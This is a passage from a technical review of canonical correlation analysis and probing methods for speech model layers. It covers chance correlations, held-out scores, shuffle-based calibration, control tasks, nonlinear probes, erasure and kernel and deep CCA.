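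$$\hat\rho_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}\left(1-\frac{q}{n}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}\left(1-\frac{p}{n}\right)}$$

For $p = 768$, $q = 500$ and $n = 7{,}000$, the two terms are 0.319 and 0.252, which add up to 0.571. When $p + q = n$, the formula gives $p/n + q/n = 1$. This is the correct limit, because two subspaces must share a line if their dimensions add up to more than that of the whole space. With 768 and 500 dimensions, the largest fitted correlation therefore reaches 1 at about 1,270 samples, when there are still far more samples than dimensions in either feature set.

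These sizes match the word-identity analysis, which has 500 words and about 7,000 segments. One-hot labels are not Gaussian, but only one view has to be, because a Gaussian view has no preferred orientation, whatever the other view contains. If a layer output only Gaussian noise, its largest fitted correlation with 39 phone labels would still be about 0.40. The mean of the squared correlations is again $p/n$, where $p$ is the width of the larger view, so a plain mean of the correlations would be at most 0.33 in both cases.

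### Real signals among the chance ones

A real correlation has to stand out from this background before an analyst can detect it. *Canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2017) proved that there is a threshold below which it merges with the edge of the chance correlations. In the notation above, Bykhovskaya and Gorin give the threshold as

$$\rho^2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(n/p - 1)(n/q - 1)}}$$

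For 768 and 500 dimensions and 7,000 samples, $\rho$ is about 0.31. Their formulas for a single real correlation, with all others equal to zero, give these values:

| True correlation | Largest fitted correlation | Angle between fitted and true direction in the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 35° |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 15° |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 10° |

A true correlation of 0.3 has no detectable effect on the largest fitted one. Stronger correlations are detectable, but their fitted values are too high and the fitted direction is tilted away from the true one. Both errors are much smaller when the relationship is strong. An analyst can invert the formula to correct a fitted 0.64 to 0.5, but only if a few correlations are real and the many others are zero. That is unlikely for word identity, where a good layer should have hundreds of real correlations.

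These chance correlations could inflate the 2021 curves of Pasad and colleagues, which lack held-out scores. Their comparison with GloVe used 4,800 segments. With that many segments, unregularized CCA would give a root-mean-square correlation of about 0.46 for a Large model, which has 1,024 numbers per vector, even if its vectors were unrelated to GloVe's. The positions of the peaks are more reliable than their heights, because all transformer layers in a model have the same width and therefore the same chance level.

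Another experiment by Kornblith and colleagues suggests that CCA can work well under such conditions. They trained ten copies of a network from different random starting weights, then checked whether each layer was most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other copies. PWCCA found the right layer only 11% of the time in image networks with ten layers, but 87–96% of the time in translation transformers with 12 sublayers, depending on where in the sublayer they took the vectors.

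The transformer test used 75,804 tokens and layers of equal width. In the image networks, the early layers are much wider than the late ones. If a whole feature map is treated as one vector, the first layers have 16,384 features for 50,000 training images, which is enough to produce very high correlations by chance. Kornblith and colleagues attribute the failure to CCA's insensitivity to scale, but the two kinds of network differ in too many ways to separate that explanation from chance correlation. Speech models are more like the transformers, although 7,000 samples is less than a tenth of the number used in the transformer test.

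### What held-out scores repair

When two views are unrelated, their correlation on held-out data averages zero, with a standard error of about 0.04 for 700 test examples. Using held-out data therefore removes the false positives, but it does not recover the true correlation, because noise in the fitting data still shifts the projections away from the correct directions.

The size of the error is easy to calculate for a single target. If the features are Gaussian and the best possible linear map would achieve a correlation of $\rho$, then, approximately,

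$$r_{\text{fitted}} = \sqrt{\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)\frac{p}{n-1}}, \qquad r_{\text{held-out}} = \frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + (1-\rho^2)\frac{p}{n-p-2}}}$$

With 768 features, 7,000 fitting examples and a true correlation of 0.5, the fitted value is 0.58 and the held-out value is 0.43. Increasing the width to 1,024 features changes these to 0.60 and 0.41. Because greater width raises fitted scores and lowers held-out ones, a small difference between a Base and a Large model could come from width alone. Within one model, the held-out error compresses the low end of the curve, so a weak but real relationship may look like no relationship.

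The held-out score fairly measures how well an analyst can recover the property from this many examples, which is often what a user of the model wants to know. It is also a lower bound on how much linear information the layer contains, and it will approach that amount only with more data.

### Regularization and truncation

Regularization makes the fitted projections less noisy, which can raise the held-out score. Its effect on a layer is easiest to see along the layer's principal directions, the uncorrelated directions into which one can divide its variance. In the version that Kornblith and colleagues analyse, adding a constant $\kappa$ multiplies the contribution of a direction with variance $\lambda$ to the sum of squared singular values by

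$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \kappa}$$

A direction with variance far above $\kappa$ keeps almost all its weight, one with variance equal to $\kappa$ keeps half, and one with variance far below $\kappa$ loses nearly all of it. The layer then behaves as if it had fewer dimensions, which reduces chance correlations and makes the calculation possible even when $p > n$.

Regularization makes CCA depend on the scale of the features. As $\kappa$ grows without limit in both views, regularized CCA, suitably normalized, becomes linear CKA. If $\kappa$ grows without limit in only one view, the result is the variance explained by a linear regression. The choice of $\kappa$ therefore affects what the score means as well as how stable it is. Pasad and colleagues choose it by cross-validation on their development examples, but Kornblith and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and makes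 the score depend on sample size, since more data usually calls for less regularization. Their objection matters less for locating phones, where the purpose of the fit is to predict new examples well.

SVCCA goes further and deletes low-variance directions. If 100 of 768 directions remain, the chance correlation with a single unrelated target falls from 0.33 to 0.12. But the 99% variance rule may keep 100 directions in one layer and 600 in the next, where the chance correlation would be 0.29. If the analyst measures correlation on the same data used to fit the CCA, truncation can then make the correlation vary across layers because of noise alone. Truncation can also delete a low-variance phone cue, as in the two-feature layer described earlier.

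Discarding features can lower scores in a different way. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, studied comparisons between artificial networks and brains, where researchers can record only some of the neurons. They modelled the recording as a random projection of the full population and found that with too few neurons, both CKA and a form of SVCCA with ten directions per view underestimate similarity. As the number of recorded neurons falls, their principal directions diverge from those of the full population, starting with the low-variance ones, so the comparison misses some of the real overlap.

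Kang and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the population's variances fall off as a power law, then estimating how far each direction has drifted. They can recover only the leading directions, because the others retain too little information. In speech models every unit is available, so this bias arises only if an analyst samples units to save computation or compares a layer with brain recordings. It has the opposite sign to the bias caused by too few examples, but the two do not necessarily cancel.

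### Estimating chance by shuffling

PWCCA gives little protection against chance correlations, even though it reduces the influence of some noisy directions. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested similarity measures on unrelated random data and found that PWCCA approaches its maximum once the number of dimensions reaches the number of samples. The plain mean of the correlations peaks at about the same point, then falls as dimensions are added. It falls because the covariance matrices no longer have full rank, so the lower value does not mean that the fit is more trustworthy.

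Gröger and colleagues propose estimating the chance level directly. One shuffles the examples in one view so that they no longer match those in the other, recomputes the score, and repeats this, 200 times in their experiments. Let $\tau$ be the value that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.45 with a threshold of 0.35 becomes 0.15, and a perfect score remains 1. This rescaling works for PWCCA and SVCCA as well as for measures that have no convenient formula. It provides a sound zero point but does not estimate the true correlation, and a weak relationship can score exactly zero.

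Shuffling can also correct for the bias from picking the highest-scoring layer. The maximum of 24 noisy scores is on average higher than a single score, so deeper models have an advantage even on unrelated data. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer, take the maximum score from each shuffle, and set the threshold from those maxima, because correcting each layer separately does not remove the advantage. The effect should be fairly small in speech models because neighbouring layers have similar scores, but it matters when comparing the peak scores of a 12-layer and a 24-layer model.

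Such corrections can change a study's conclusions. Earlier work had reported that the representations of image and language models become more alike as the models grow. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis on 204 pairs of models with 1,024 examples, calibration removed the trend for SVCCA and other measures of overall geometry. The trend remained for measures based only on whether examples have the same nearest neighbours.

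### Frames and segments come in groups

All the calculations so far assume independent samples. But a speech frame in the middle of a vowel is usually very similar to the next one, and self-attention adds further dependence between frames of the same recording.

The 180,000 frames in a mel-feature sample are thus worth far fewer independent ones. Suppose that successive values correlate 0.9 in both the layer's features and the mel features, and that the correlation falls geometrically with distance. A chance correlation between two such series varies as much as it would with

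$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1 - 0.9^2}{1 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.105\,n$$

independent samples, or about 19,000. Putting this number into Wachter's formula raises the largest chance correlation between 768 features and 80 mel features from 0.09 to about 0.26. This is only a rough guide, because the formula itself assumes independence. Bykhovskaya and Gorin warn that one can relax this assumption only slightly in the classical test for a relationship between two views.

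Held-out scores do not help if the split ignores which frames belong to the same recording or speaker. When an analyst assigns frames to the fitting and test sets at random, many test frames have a neighbour from the same vowel in the fitting set. The analyst should keep each recording within one set, or all of a speaker's recordings if the question concerns new voices. Pooling frames into phones reduces the problem but does not remove it, since a sample of 7,000 phones may include several from one sentence.

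Similarly, shuffling individual frames destroys the smoothness of the series, so the resulting threshold is too low. For grouped samples, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffles that preserve the groups, for example by swapping whole blocks. In speech, one could pair each recording's layer vectors with the mel features of a different recording, cut to the same length.

### Random labels for words

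Words form groups too, and this affects the evidence on syntax and meaning. The part-of-speech and word-sense vectors are fixed for each written word, so word recognition alone may account for part of the syntax and meaning scores. The linear map only has to learn which attributes go with each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this kind of memorization in text models. Their control task gives each distinct word a random label, which stays the same every time the word appears. A probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and memorizing its label. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

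On the text model ELMo, linear probes and probes with a hidden layer were almost equally accurate at part-of-speech tagging, but the linear ones were much more selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second, but substantially less selective. Subtracting what word identity contributes could shift a layer-wise curve for syntax in the same way.

In the speech analyses, a linear map has more than enough freedom to memorize. If a layer gave each word one fixed vector, unrelated to grammar or meaning, a linear map could still separate every possible labelling of 500 words in 768 dimensions, by Cover's theorem. For larger vocabularies, the chance calculation would use the number of words instead of the number of samples, because more recordings of a word would add nothing new. If all words were equally frequent, the correlation with a single random attribute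 would be as follows.

| View | Segments | Words | Chance correlation, 768 features | Chance correlation, 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sense attributes | 167,000 | 4,000 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Part-of-speech attributes | 314,000 | 8,500 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

A random split of the segments would not reduce these values, because nearly every test word would also occur in the fitting data. Real layers produce somewhat different vectors for each recording of a word, which makes memorization harder. But a score of 0.4 for word sense would still be hard to interpret without a control.

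That control requires exchanging attribute vectors between words, so that every recording of "family" receives the vector of, say, "river". This is a control task, done as a restricted shuffle with words as the groups. Ordinary shuffling gives different recordings of "family" different vectors, so a layer that encodes only word identity will easily score higher with the real vectors than with the shuffled ones. Running the restricted shuffle on every layer would give a second curve to compare with the real one.

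Another remedy is to split the data by word type, so that no word appears in both the training and test sets. It is unclear whether anyone has computed the layer-by-layer curves for syntax and word sense in speech models this way. The consonant-cluster probes described earlier would also benefit from this split.

A split by word type would still leave some ambiguity. A layer that represents the sound of "-ing" or "-ed" often provides enough information to classify an unfamiliar word as a verb, even if it represents nothing about the sentence. Testing whether a layer uses context would require labels for each occurrence, so that "fall" is a noun in one recording and a verb in another, and word identity alone cannot separate the two.

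## What a linear measure misses and what it can still show

Held-out scores and controls guard against chance correlations, but a linear measure can still miss a real nonlinear relationship. How much this matters depends on whether the claim is that a property is present in a layer, linearly accessible there, or used by the model. A property is present if some procedure, however complicated, could recover it from the layer's vectors. It is linearly accessible if a weighted sum of each vector's entries is enough to recover it. The model uses it if changing how the layer encodes the property would change the model's output.

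CCA measures how accessible a property is to a linear map. A high held-out score also shows that the property is present in the representation, because a linear map is one way to recover it. A low score does not show that the property is absent, and no score is evidence about whether the model uses it.

### A label that no linear map can recover

Suppose a layer has two independent features, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product:

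| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y = x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

The features fix the label completely. But whichever value one feature has, the label is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. For any weights $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathrm{cov}(a x_1 + b x_2,\; y) = a\,E[x_1^2 x_2] + b\,E[x_1 x_2^2] = a\,E[x_2] + b\,E[x_1] = 0$$

The canonical correlation is therefore exactly 0, and more data will not change that. (A straight line can still label three of the four combinations correctly by cutting off one corner. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, does not find this line, because its loss is lowest when it gives every example a probability of one half.)

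If the layer had a third feature equal to $x_1x_2$, the canonical correlation would be 1, although the third feature adds no information. A network can compute it with two units that replace negative values with zero:

$$x_1x_2 = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\, -x_1-x_2) - 1$$

Every transformer layer includes a nonlinear step much like this one, so a CCA score could in principle jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring layers.

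A correlation of exactly zero requires perfectly balanced features. If $x_1$ is +1 in 90% of the examples, the label equals $x_2$ 90% of the time, and the correlation between the label and $x_2$ is 0.8. Features of real speech are rarely perfectly balanced, so a property encoded nonlinearly will often still have some linear correlation with the features, and CCA is more likely to underestimate it than to miss it entirely.

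### More accessible without more information

The rule that a layer cannot add information about the recording as a whole is known as the data processing inequality. If $Y$ is a property of the speech and $H_\ell$ is the complete output of layer $\ell$, then

$$I(Y; H_{\ell+1}) \le I(Y; H_\ell)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. "More phonetic information" is therefore the wrong reading of a rising curve when the whole utterance is considered. The waveform already has all the phonetic information, and the later layers make it easier to recover. Only single frames and pooled segments can gain information, from the frames around them.

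Linear accessibility can rise because it depends on what the analyst allows as a predictor. One measure that includes this restriction is predictive $\mathcal{V}$-information, which Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, applied to language models that accept audio. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the permitted family of predictors,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y) = H(Y) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} E\left[-\log_2 f(Y \mid H)\right]$$

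$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before one looks at the vectors. When $\mathcal{V}$ contains only linear probes, the two features in the product example provide 0 bits, and adding the third raises this to 1 bit. When $\mathcal{V}$ also contains networks with a hidden layer, the features provide 1 bit with or without the third. *InsideSSL* (2026), which runs linear probes on several self-supervised speech models, likewise describes these probes as measuring the "immediate accessibility" of information.

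### How strong a probe should be

Researchers have argued for years about whether probes of text and image networks should be simple. Alain and Bengio (2017), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a linear classifier on each layer of image networks and found that its error fell steadily with depth. Linear probes made sense there because an image classifier ends in a linear layer, so the layers before it have to make the classes linearly separable. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks added a practical reason for keeping probes simple, since a flexible probe can memorize labels unrelated to language.

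Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy. They treat a probe as a way to estimate mutual information. For any probe $q$,

$$I(Y; H) \ge H(Y) - E\left[-\log_2 q(Y \mid H)\right]$$

A better probe gives a tighter bound, so choosing a worse one only makes the estimate worse. On this view, a strong probe that "learns the task itself" is not a problem, because it can predict new examples only if the representation contains the necessary information.

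Defenders of simple probes can reply that a perfect probe would be useless for comparing layers because, by the data processing inequality, it would do at least as well on the waveform as on any layer's complete output. Pimentel and colleagues make the same point about text, where a sentence already contains all the information in its representation. They conclude that researchers who care about ease of extraction need to define it. Linear extractability is one definition, but it is somewhat arbitrary for a middle layer, whose output goes into further nonlinear layers that could compute $x_1x_2$.

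Much of this disagreement disappears once each side states the claim it wants to test. A researcher who wants to know whether a property is present should use the strongest probe the data can support. Someone choosing a layer for a small classifier should use a probe about as simple as that classifier.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that takes the effort of learning into account. Suppose two people both have the vectors, but only one has the labels and wants to send them in as few bits as possible. They send the first $t_1$ labels without a model, train a probe on them, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ classes and block boundaries $t_1 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total length is

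$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Here is an invented case with 7,000 segments and 39 phones, which would take about 37,000 bits without a probe:

| Segments | Bits per label, layer A | Bits per label, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
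| 501–1,000 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 4,001–7,000 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total length | 12,700 | 16,400 |

The probe eventually performs equally well on both layers, but it needs more examples on layer B, which makes the code longer. Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment and found that description length separated real tags from random labels more clearly than accuracy did, and depended less on the probe's settings.

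Description length does not remove the need to choose a family of probes, however. A linear probe would never compress the labels in the product example, however many examples it had. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of text models, makes the choice visible by reporting both kinds of probe. It computes Hewitt and Liang's selectivity for each and takes the difference:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\ell = \mathrm{Sel}_\ell^{\text{nonlinear}} - \mathrm{Sel}_\ell^{\text{linear}}$$

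A positive gap suggests that the layer has nonlinear structure related to the property. If the gap is negative, the extra capacity mostly helped the probe memorize.

### Similar CCA scores, very different word matching

In speech, the clearest evidence that a CCA score can be too high comes from comparing wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. Their scores for word identity are similar, but Pasad and colleagues found that WavLM was much better at acoustic word discrimination, which means deciding whether two recorded segments are the same word. They averaged each segment's frames and called two segments the same word if the cosine distance between the averages was small enough. They measured success by average precision, which is 1 if every matching pair is closer together than every non-matching pair.

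They then compared the segments frame by frame using dynamic time warping, which stretches one segment to align its frames with the most similar frames in the other. Results improved for all the models they tested this way, and the difference between models narrowed. In a third experiment, they trained a single-layer recurrent network on about 10,000 labelled word segments from telephone conversations. Average precision reached 0.93 with wav2vec 2.0 Base, 0.94 with HuBERT Base and 0.95 with WavLM Base, compared with 0.84 for an earlier system that used mel features.

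These experiments do not establish that wav2vec 2.0 encodes words nonlinearly, because comparing raw vectors by cosine distance can fail even when the code is linear. In the earlier example of a two-feature layer with a strong speaker feature and a weak phone cue, the cosine distance would depend almost entirely on the speaker, whereas CCA recovers the cue. Time warping helps because it keeps the order of the frames, which is unrelated to linearity. The recurrent network adds frame order, labelled training data and nonlinearity at once, so we cannot tell which of these closed the gap.

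Pasad and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0 spreads word information over the frames in a way that averaging obscures. This fits another of their results, that in wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base, averaging only the second quarter of a word worked better than averaging the whole word. Anyone who plans to search recordings by comparing raw vectors should test that directly, because two models with equal CCA scores may perform very differently.

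### Linear and nonlinear probes on the same layers

A direct test for nonlinear structure changes only the probe and keeps the vectors, labels and data split the same. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained HuBERT Base from scratch and classified 38 phones from each layer's frames, using probes with and without a hidden layer of 256 units. Both probes did best on the same layer at all three checkpoints compared. This was layer 5 at the end of the first training round and layer 9 at two points in the second.

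In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this for speaking style, using recordings of the same sentences in seven styles, including whispering and laughing. They compared the two kinds of probe at 19 layers of four models, always testing on a speaker absent from the training data. The table gives their results for Whisper large-v2 and the phone results for HuBERT's top layers.

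| Model and layers | Property | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, round 1, layers 10–12 | phone (mean F1) | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| HuBERT, round 2, layers 10–12 | phone (mean F1) | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Whisper, layer 0 | style (accuracy) | 50.0% | 47.9% |
| Whisper, layer 15 | style (accuracy) | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| Whisper, layer 24 | style (accuracy) | 83.5% | 82.2% |
| Whisper, layer 31 | style (accuracy) | 81.6% | 80.4% |

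Neither study found that nonlinearity changed the overall shape of the curve. In HuBERT, the hidden layer helped more in the first-round network than in the second-round one. Phones may therefore have become more linearly accessible in the top layers, but this is weak evidence because there was only one network per round.

Across the 19 layers that Koduru and colleagues tested, the nonlinear probe's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probe's to 0.4 points above it, and averaged 1.0 point below. These results don't justify their conclusion that the linear probes decode nearly as much as any probe could. A network with a hidden layer can closely imitate a linear classifier, so if it does worse, the likely cause is its training or overfitting. Each probe learned from only three speakers, and a nonlinear probe trained on more data might find structure that this one missed.

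A decline across layers can also persist with a nonlinear probe. In the second-round HuBERT of Tanibata and colleagues, a probe with a hidden layer explained 89% of the variance in pitch from the lowest layers but only about 69% from layer 8. The same layers still encoded well whether the pitch was high or low for that speaker. The middle layers therefore seem to discard or obscure absolute pitch but keep relative pitch, so measuring only pitch in hertz would be misleading.

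The layers a probe weights most heavily change when the probe is much larger and can also use the order of the frames. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models on seven tasks with two task networks, or probing heads, each reading a learned weighted sum of the layers. For emotion recognition, the simpler head averaged all the frames and applied a linear classifier, and its weight was on layers above the ninth. The larger head, a time-delay network that examines patterns over several frames, spread its weight over many layers, though with data2vec Base it mostly used the lowest two.

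Learned layer weights are an unreliable guide on their own, but Zaiem and colleagues also swapped them between the simple head and the larger one. The larger head's mean accuracy over four models was 73.3% with its own weights and 68.6% with the simple head's. The simple head did equally well with either set. The lower layers therefore seem to contain emotional cues that averaging and a linear map cannot use.

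The choice of head also affects how the models rank. The rank correlation between the models' results with the two heads was 0.97 for speech recognition on LibriSpeech, but 0.66 for intent classification, 0.34 for emotion recognition and 0.15 for recognising Basque. For intent classification, the average difference between Large and Base models shrank from 14.2 points to 3.3. These numbers do not measure the effect of nonlinearity alone, because the heads also differ in size and in their use of frame order. But they suggest that a CCA curve is a safer guide for recognising phones than for tasks where the timing of cues matters.

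### Position on a circle

Timing within words is a good candidate for a nonlinear code in real speech models. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) grouped words by duration, averaged their vectors at each time step, and projected the averages onto two dimensions. The averages trace nearly a full circle from the start to the end of a word. In HuBERT, the angle around the circle changes almost perfectly linearly with the proportion of the word that has passed ($R^2 = 0.983$). They found similar circles in nine other models, including wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and Whisper, but not in mel features.

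In an idealized version, the layer outputs $(\cos 2\pi d, \sin 2\pi d)$, where $d$ is the elapsed proportion of the word. These two numbers determine $d$, except that the start and end of the word give the same output. Yet the best linear correlation with $d$ is only $\sqrt{6}/\pi$, or about 0.78, because no weighted sum of a sine and a cosine is a straight line.

If the analyst instead divides the word into ten equal parts and uses a one-hot label for the part, both canonical correlations rise to 0.98. A one-hot label lets CCA assign any number to each category, so only the layer's side of the comparison has to be linear. CCA with phone or word labels is therefore more flexible than a linear correlation with a single numerical property, but it still could not detect the relationship in the product example.

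The circle appears in individual frames, not only in averages. Naowarat and colleagues used a fitted two-dimensional projection of HuBERT's frames to predict a word boundary whenever a rotation finished. This gave a boundary F-score of 64.3%, compared with 43.9% for the best published method based on abrupt changes between neighbouring frames. An untrained HuBERT's averages also formed a rough circle, but its individual frames did not support good segmentation.

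### From accessible to used

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the model's representation of that property and look at the output. Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues did this with a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for speech recognition in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024). In fast speech, "clean pan" often comes out as "cleam pan", and listeners still hear "clean". Probes showed that the model's final layers shift from the spoken sound to the intended one. Interventions on the internal vectors suggested that this shift depends on a small amount of information about the neighbouring sounds.

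Audio language models can make almost no use of information that a linear probe can read from their layers. Peng and Nuchged gave four of these models spoken sentences that only intonation marked as questions or statements. In one model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, a linear probe on a late layer separated questions from statements perfectly, but the model answered "statement" every time unless the prompt described the intonation in words. In seven of the eleven combinations of model and task they tested, which also covered emotions, they found that the model encoded the contrast but made too little use of it.

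They then added the average difference between the two classes to the vector from which the model produces its answer. This moved the answer in the expected direction in all 18 cases they tested. In one, the share of angry recordings that Qwen2.5-Omni identified as angry rose from 37% to 100%, although a strong enough intervention also made the model label some neutral recordings as angry. Changing these vectors can change the output, but the model may not rely on them much when nobody intervenes.

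Koduru and colleagues found a similar gap without intervening on the model. Linear probes identified the speaking style with about 80% accuracy throughout Qwen2-Audio's language model, but Qwen2-Audio itself described the tone correctly only 19.7% of the time, where chance is 14.3%. Some gaps of this kind come from word choice, as when Qwen2.5-Omni described some sad speech as "sleepy".

Erasure tests whether a model uses a property by removing the property and checking whether the output gets worse. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) applies an erasure method, LEACE, to speech recognisers. If every class has the same average vector, no linear classifier can learn to tell the classes apart, so LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. It whitens the vectors and removes the directions that covary with the labels.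 These are the directions that CCA finds, so LEACE reduces every canonical correlation with the labels to zero on the data used to fit it. In the product example, these correlations are already zero, so LEACE would remove nothing.

The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) reports that erasing gender from a recogniser's final layers barely affected its word error rate, so the recogniser seems to make little use of linearly encoded gender there. Partly removing accent directions from another recogniser increased both its overall error rate and the differences in error rate between accents. This might mean the second recogniser uses accent information, but the erased directions may also have contained phonetic detail it needs.

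The directions that CCA or a probe finds are also rarely the only ones that carry the information. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026), two methods found different subspaces of the text model BERT that predicted gender equally well. In HuBERT's layer 11, phones remained easy to recover after up to 500 of the 768 dimensions, chosen for their relation to speaker identity, were removed. LEACE did not completely remove phone and speaker information from recordings it had not been fitted on. If erasing a property leaves a model's output unchanged, the model may still be using that property through directions the fit missed, or through a nonlinear trace that no linear method would remove.

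## Nonlinear versions of canonical correlation analysis

In the product example, CCA would recover the label if the analyst added $x_1x_2$ to each vector as a third feature. This is impractical for a real layer. The products and squares of 768 numbers make 295,296 extra features, and no one knows in advance which matter, or whether products are the right kind of feature. Kernel CCA searches very large sets of such features without computing them one by one, and deep CCA trains neural networks to find useful ones. Both can detect relationships that ordinary CCA misses, but they can also find perfect agreement between unrelated data, so the analyst has to constrain them.

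### Kernel CCA

A kernel $k(x, x')$ is a formula for how similar two vectors are. Ordinary CCA projects a vector by taking a weighted sum of its features. Kernel CCA takes a weighted sum of its similarities to the $n$ examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x)$$

The input is the same set of pairs as before, plus a kernel for each view. The analyst computes the similarity between every two examples in a view and arranges the results in an $n \times n$ table, the Gram matrix. If $K_x$ and $K_y$ are the centred Gram matrices of the two views, then $K_x\alpha$ lists the values of $f$ on the examples. Kernel CCA chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to maximize

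$$\rho = \frac{\alpha^\top K_x K_y\, \beta}{\sqrt{\alpha^\top K_x^2\, \alpha}\,\sqrt{\beta^\top K_y^2\, \beta}}$$

The output is a set of canonical correlations, along with functions that the analyst can apply to new vectors.

Which relationships the method can find depends on the kernel. With $k(x, x') = x^\top x'$, the result is ordinary CCA. Squaring this kernel gives, for two features,

$$(x^\top x')^2 = x_1^2 x_1'^2 + 2\,(x_1x_2)(x_1'x_2') + x_2^2 x_2'^2$$

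so $f$ can now be any weighted sum of $x_1^2$, $x_1x_2$ and $x_2^2$. In the product example, the correlation rises from 0 to 1. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, allows far more functions than this. It is close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as near.

### Perfect correlation with anything

For any set of distinct vectors, the Gaussian kernel's Gram matrix is invertible before centring. *Pyrcca* (2015), which describes a software package for brain-imaging data, points out what this allows. Let $G_x$ and $G_y$ be the uncentred matrices. Pick almost any weights $\alpha$ for the first view and set

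$$\beta = G_y^{-1} G_x\, \alpha, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad G_y\, \beta = G_x\, \alpha$$

The two functions now take identical values on every example, so their correlation is 1. This argument holds even if the views are unrelated. With a narrow kernel, each function is a row of spikes, one at each example, and the analyst can set the height of each spike separately.

Karakasis and Saad show that all the canonical correlations equal 1 in this case, because the functions in each view can produce every centred list of $n$ values. Linear CCA fails in the same way when a layer has as many features as there are examples, but a Gaussian kernel causes this failure at any layer width. Using one-hot phone labels does not prevent it. The labels repeat, so their Gram matrix is not invertible, but functions of the layer's features can still match any labels, including shuffled ones.

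The usual remedy is to replace $K_x^2$ in the denominator with $K_x^2 + \lambda K_x$, and likewise for $K_y$. This penalizes functions that change sharply between nearby vectors. Even with the penalty, a high score does not by itself show that the views are related. Karakasis and Saad show that as the bandwidth shrinks towards zero, the penalized correlation approaches $1/(1+\lambda)$ whatever the data. With $\lambda = 0.1$, unrelated views would score about 0.91. They conclude that a kernel correlation is informative only when compared with the value that the same settings give for unrelated views, which an analyst can estimate by shuffling. Held-out data would also reveal the problem, because a function made of narrow spikes is almost flat away from the examples used to fit it.

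### Training a network for each view

Kernel CCA becomes expensive with large samples. For 7,000 speech segments, a Gram matrix has 49 million entries. For the 180,000 frames of a mel-feature sample, it would have 32 billion and take up about 260 gigabytes at double precision. The analyst also has to choose the kernel in advance. Andrew, Arora and colleagues (2013), in *Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis*, avoided both problems by passing each view through its own neural network and running CCA on the outputs. If each network outputs $o$ numbers per example, training maximizes the sum of the canonical correlations,

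$$\max_{\theta_1,\, \theta_2} \; \sum_{i=1}^{o} \rho_i\big(f_1(X; \theta_1),\, f_2(Y; \theta_2)\big)$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the weights of the two networks. At each step, the program computes the outputs, solves CCA for them with singular values as usual, and works out how a small change in each output would alter the sum. It then adjusts the weights to increase the sum and starts again. The result is a pair of trained networks, a final pair of linear projections, and up to $o$ correlations.

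A correlation belongs to the whole set of examples and is not a sum of separate scores for each. Andrew and colleagues tried training on small batches, but got much better results when they used all the data at every step. (Karakasis and Saad cite later work in which large enough batches were sufficient.)

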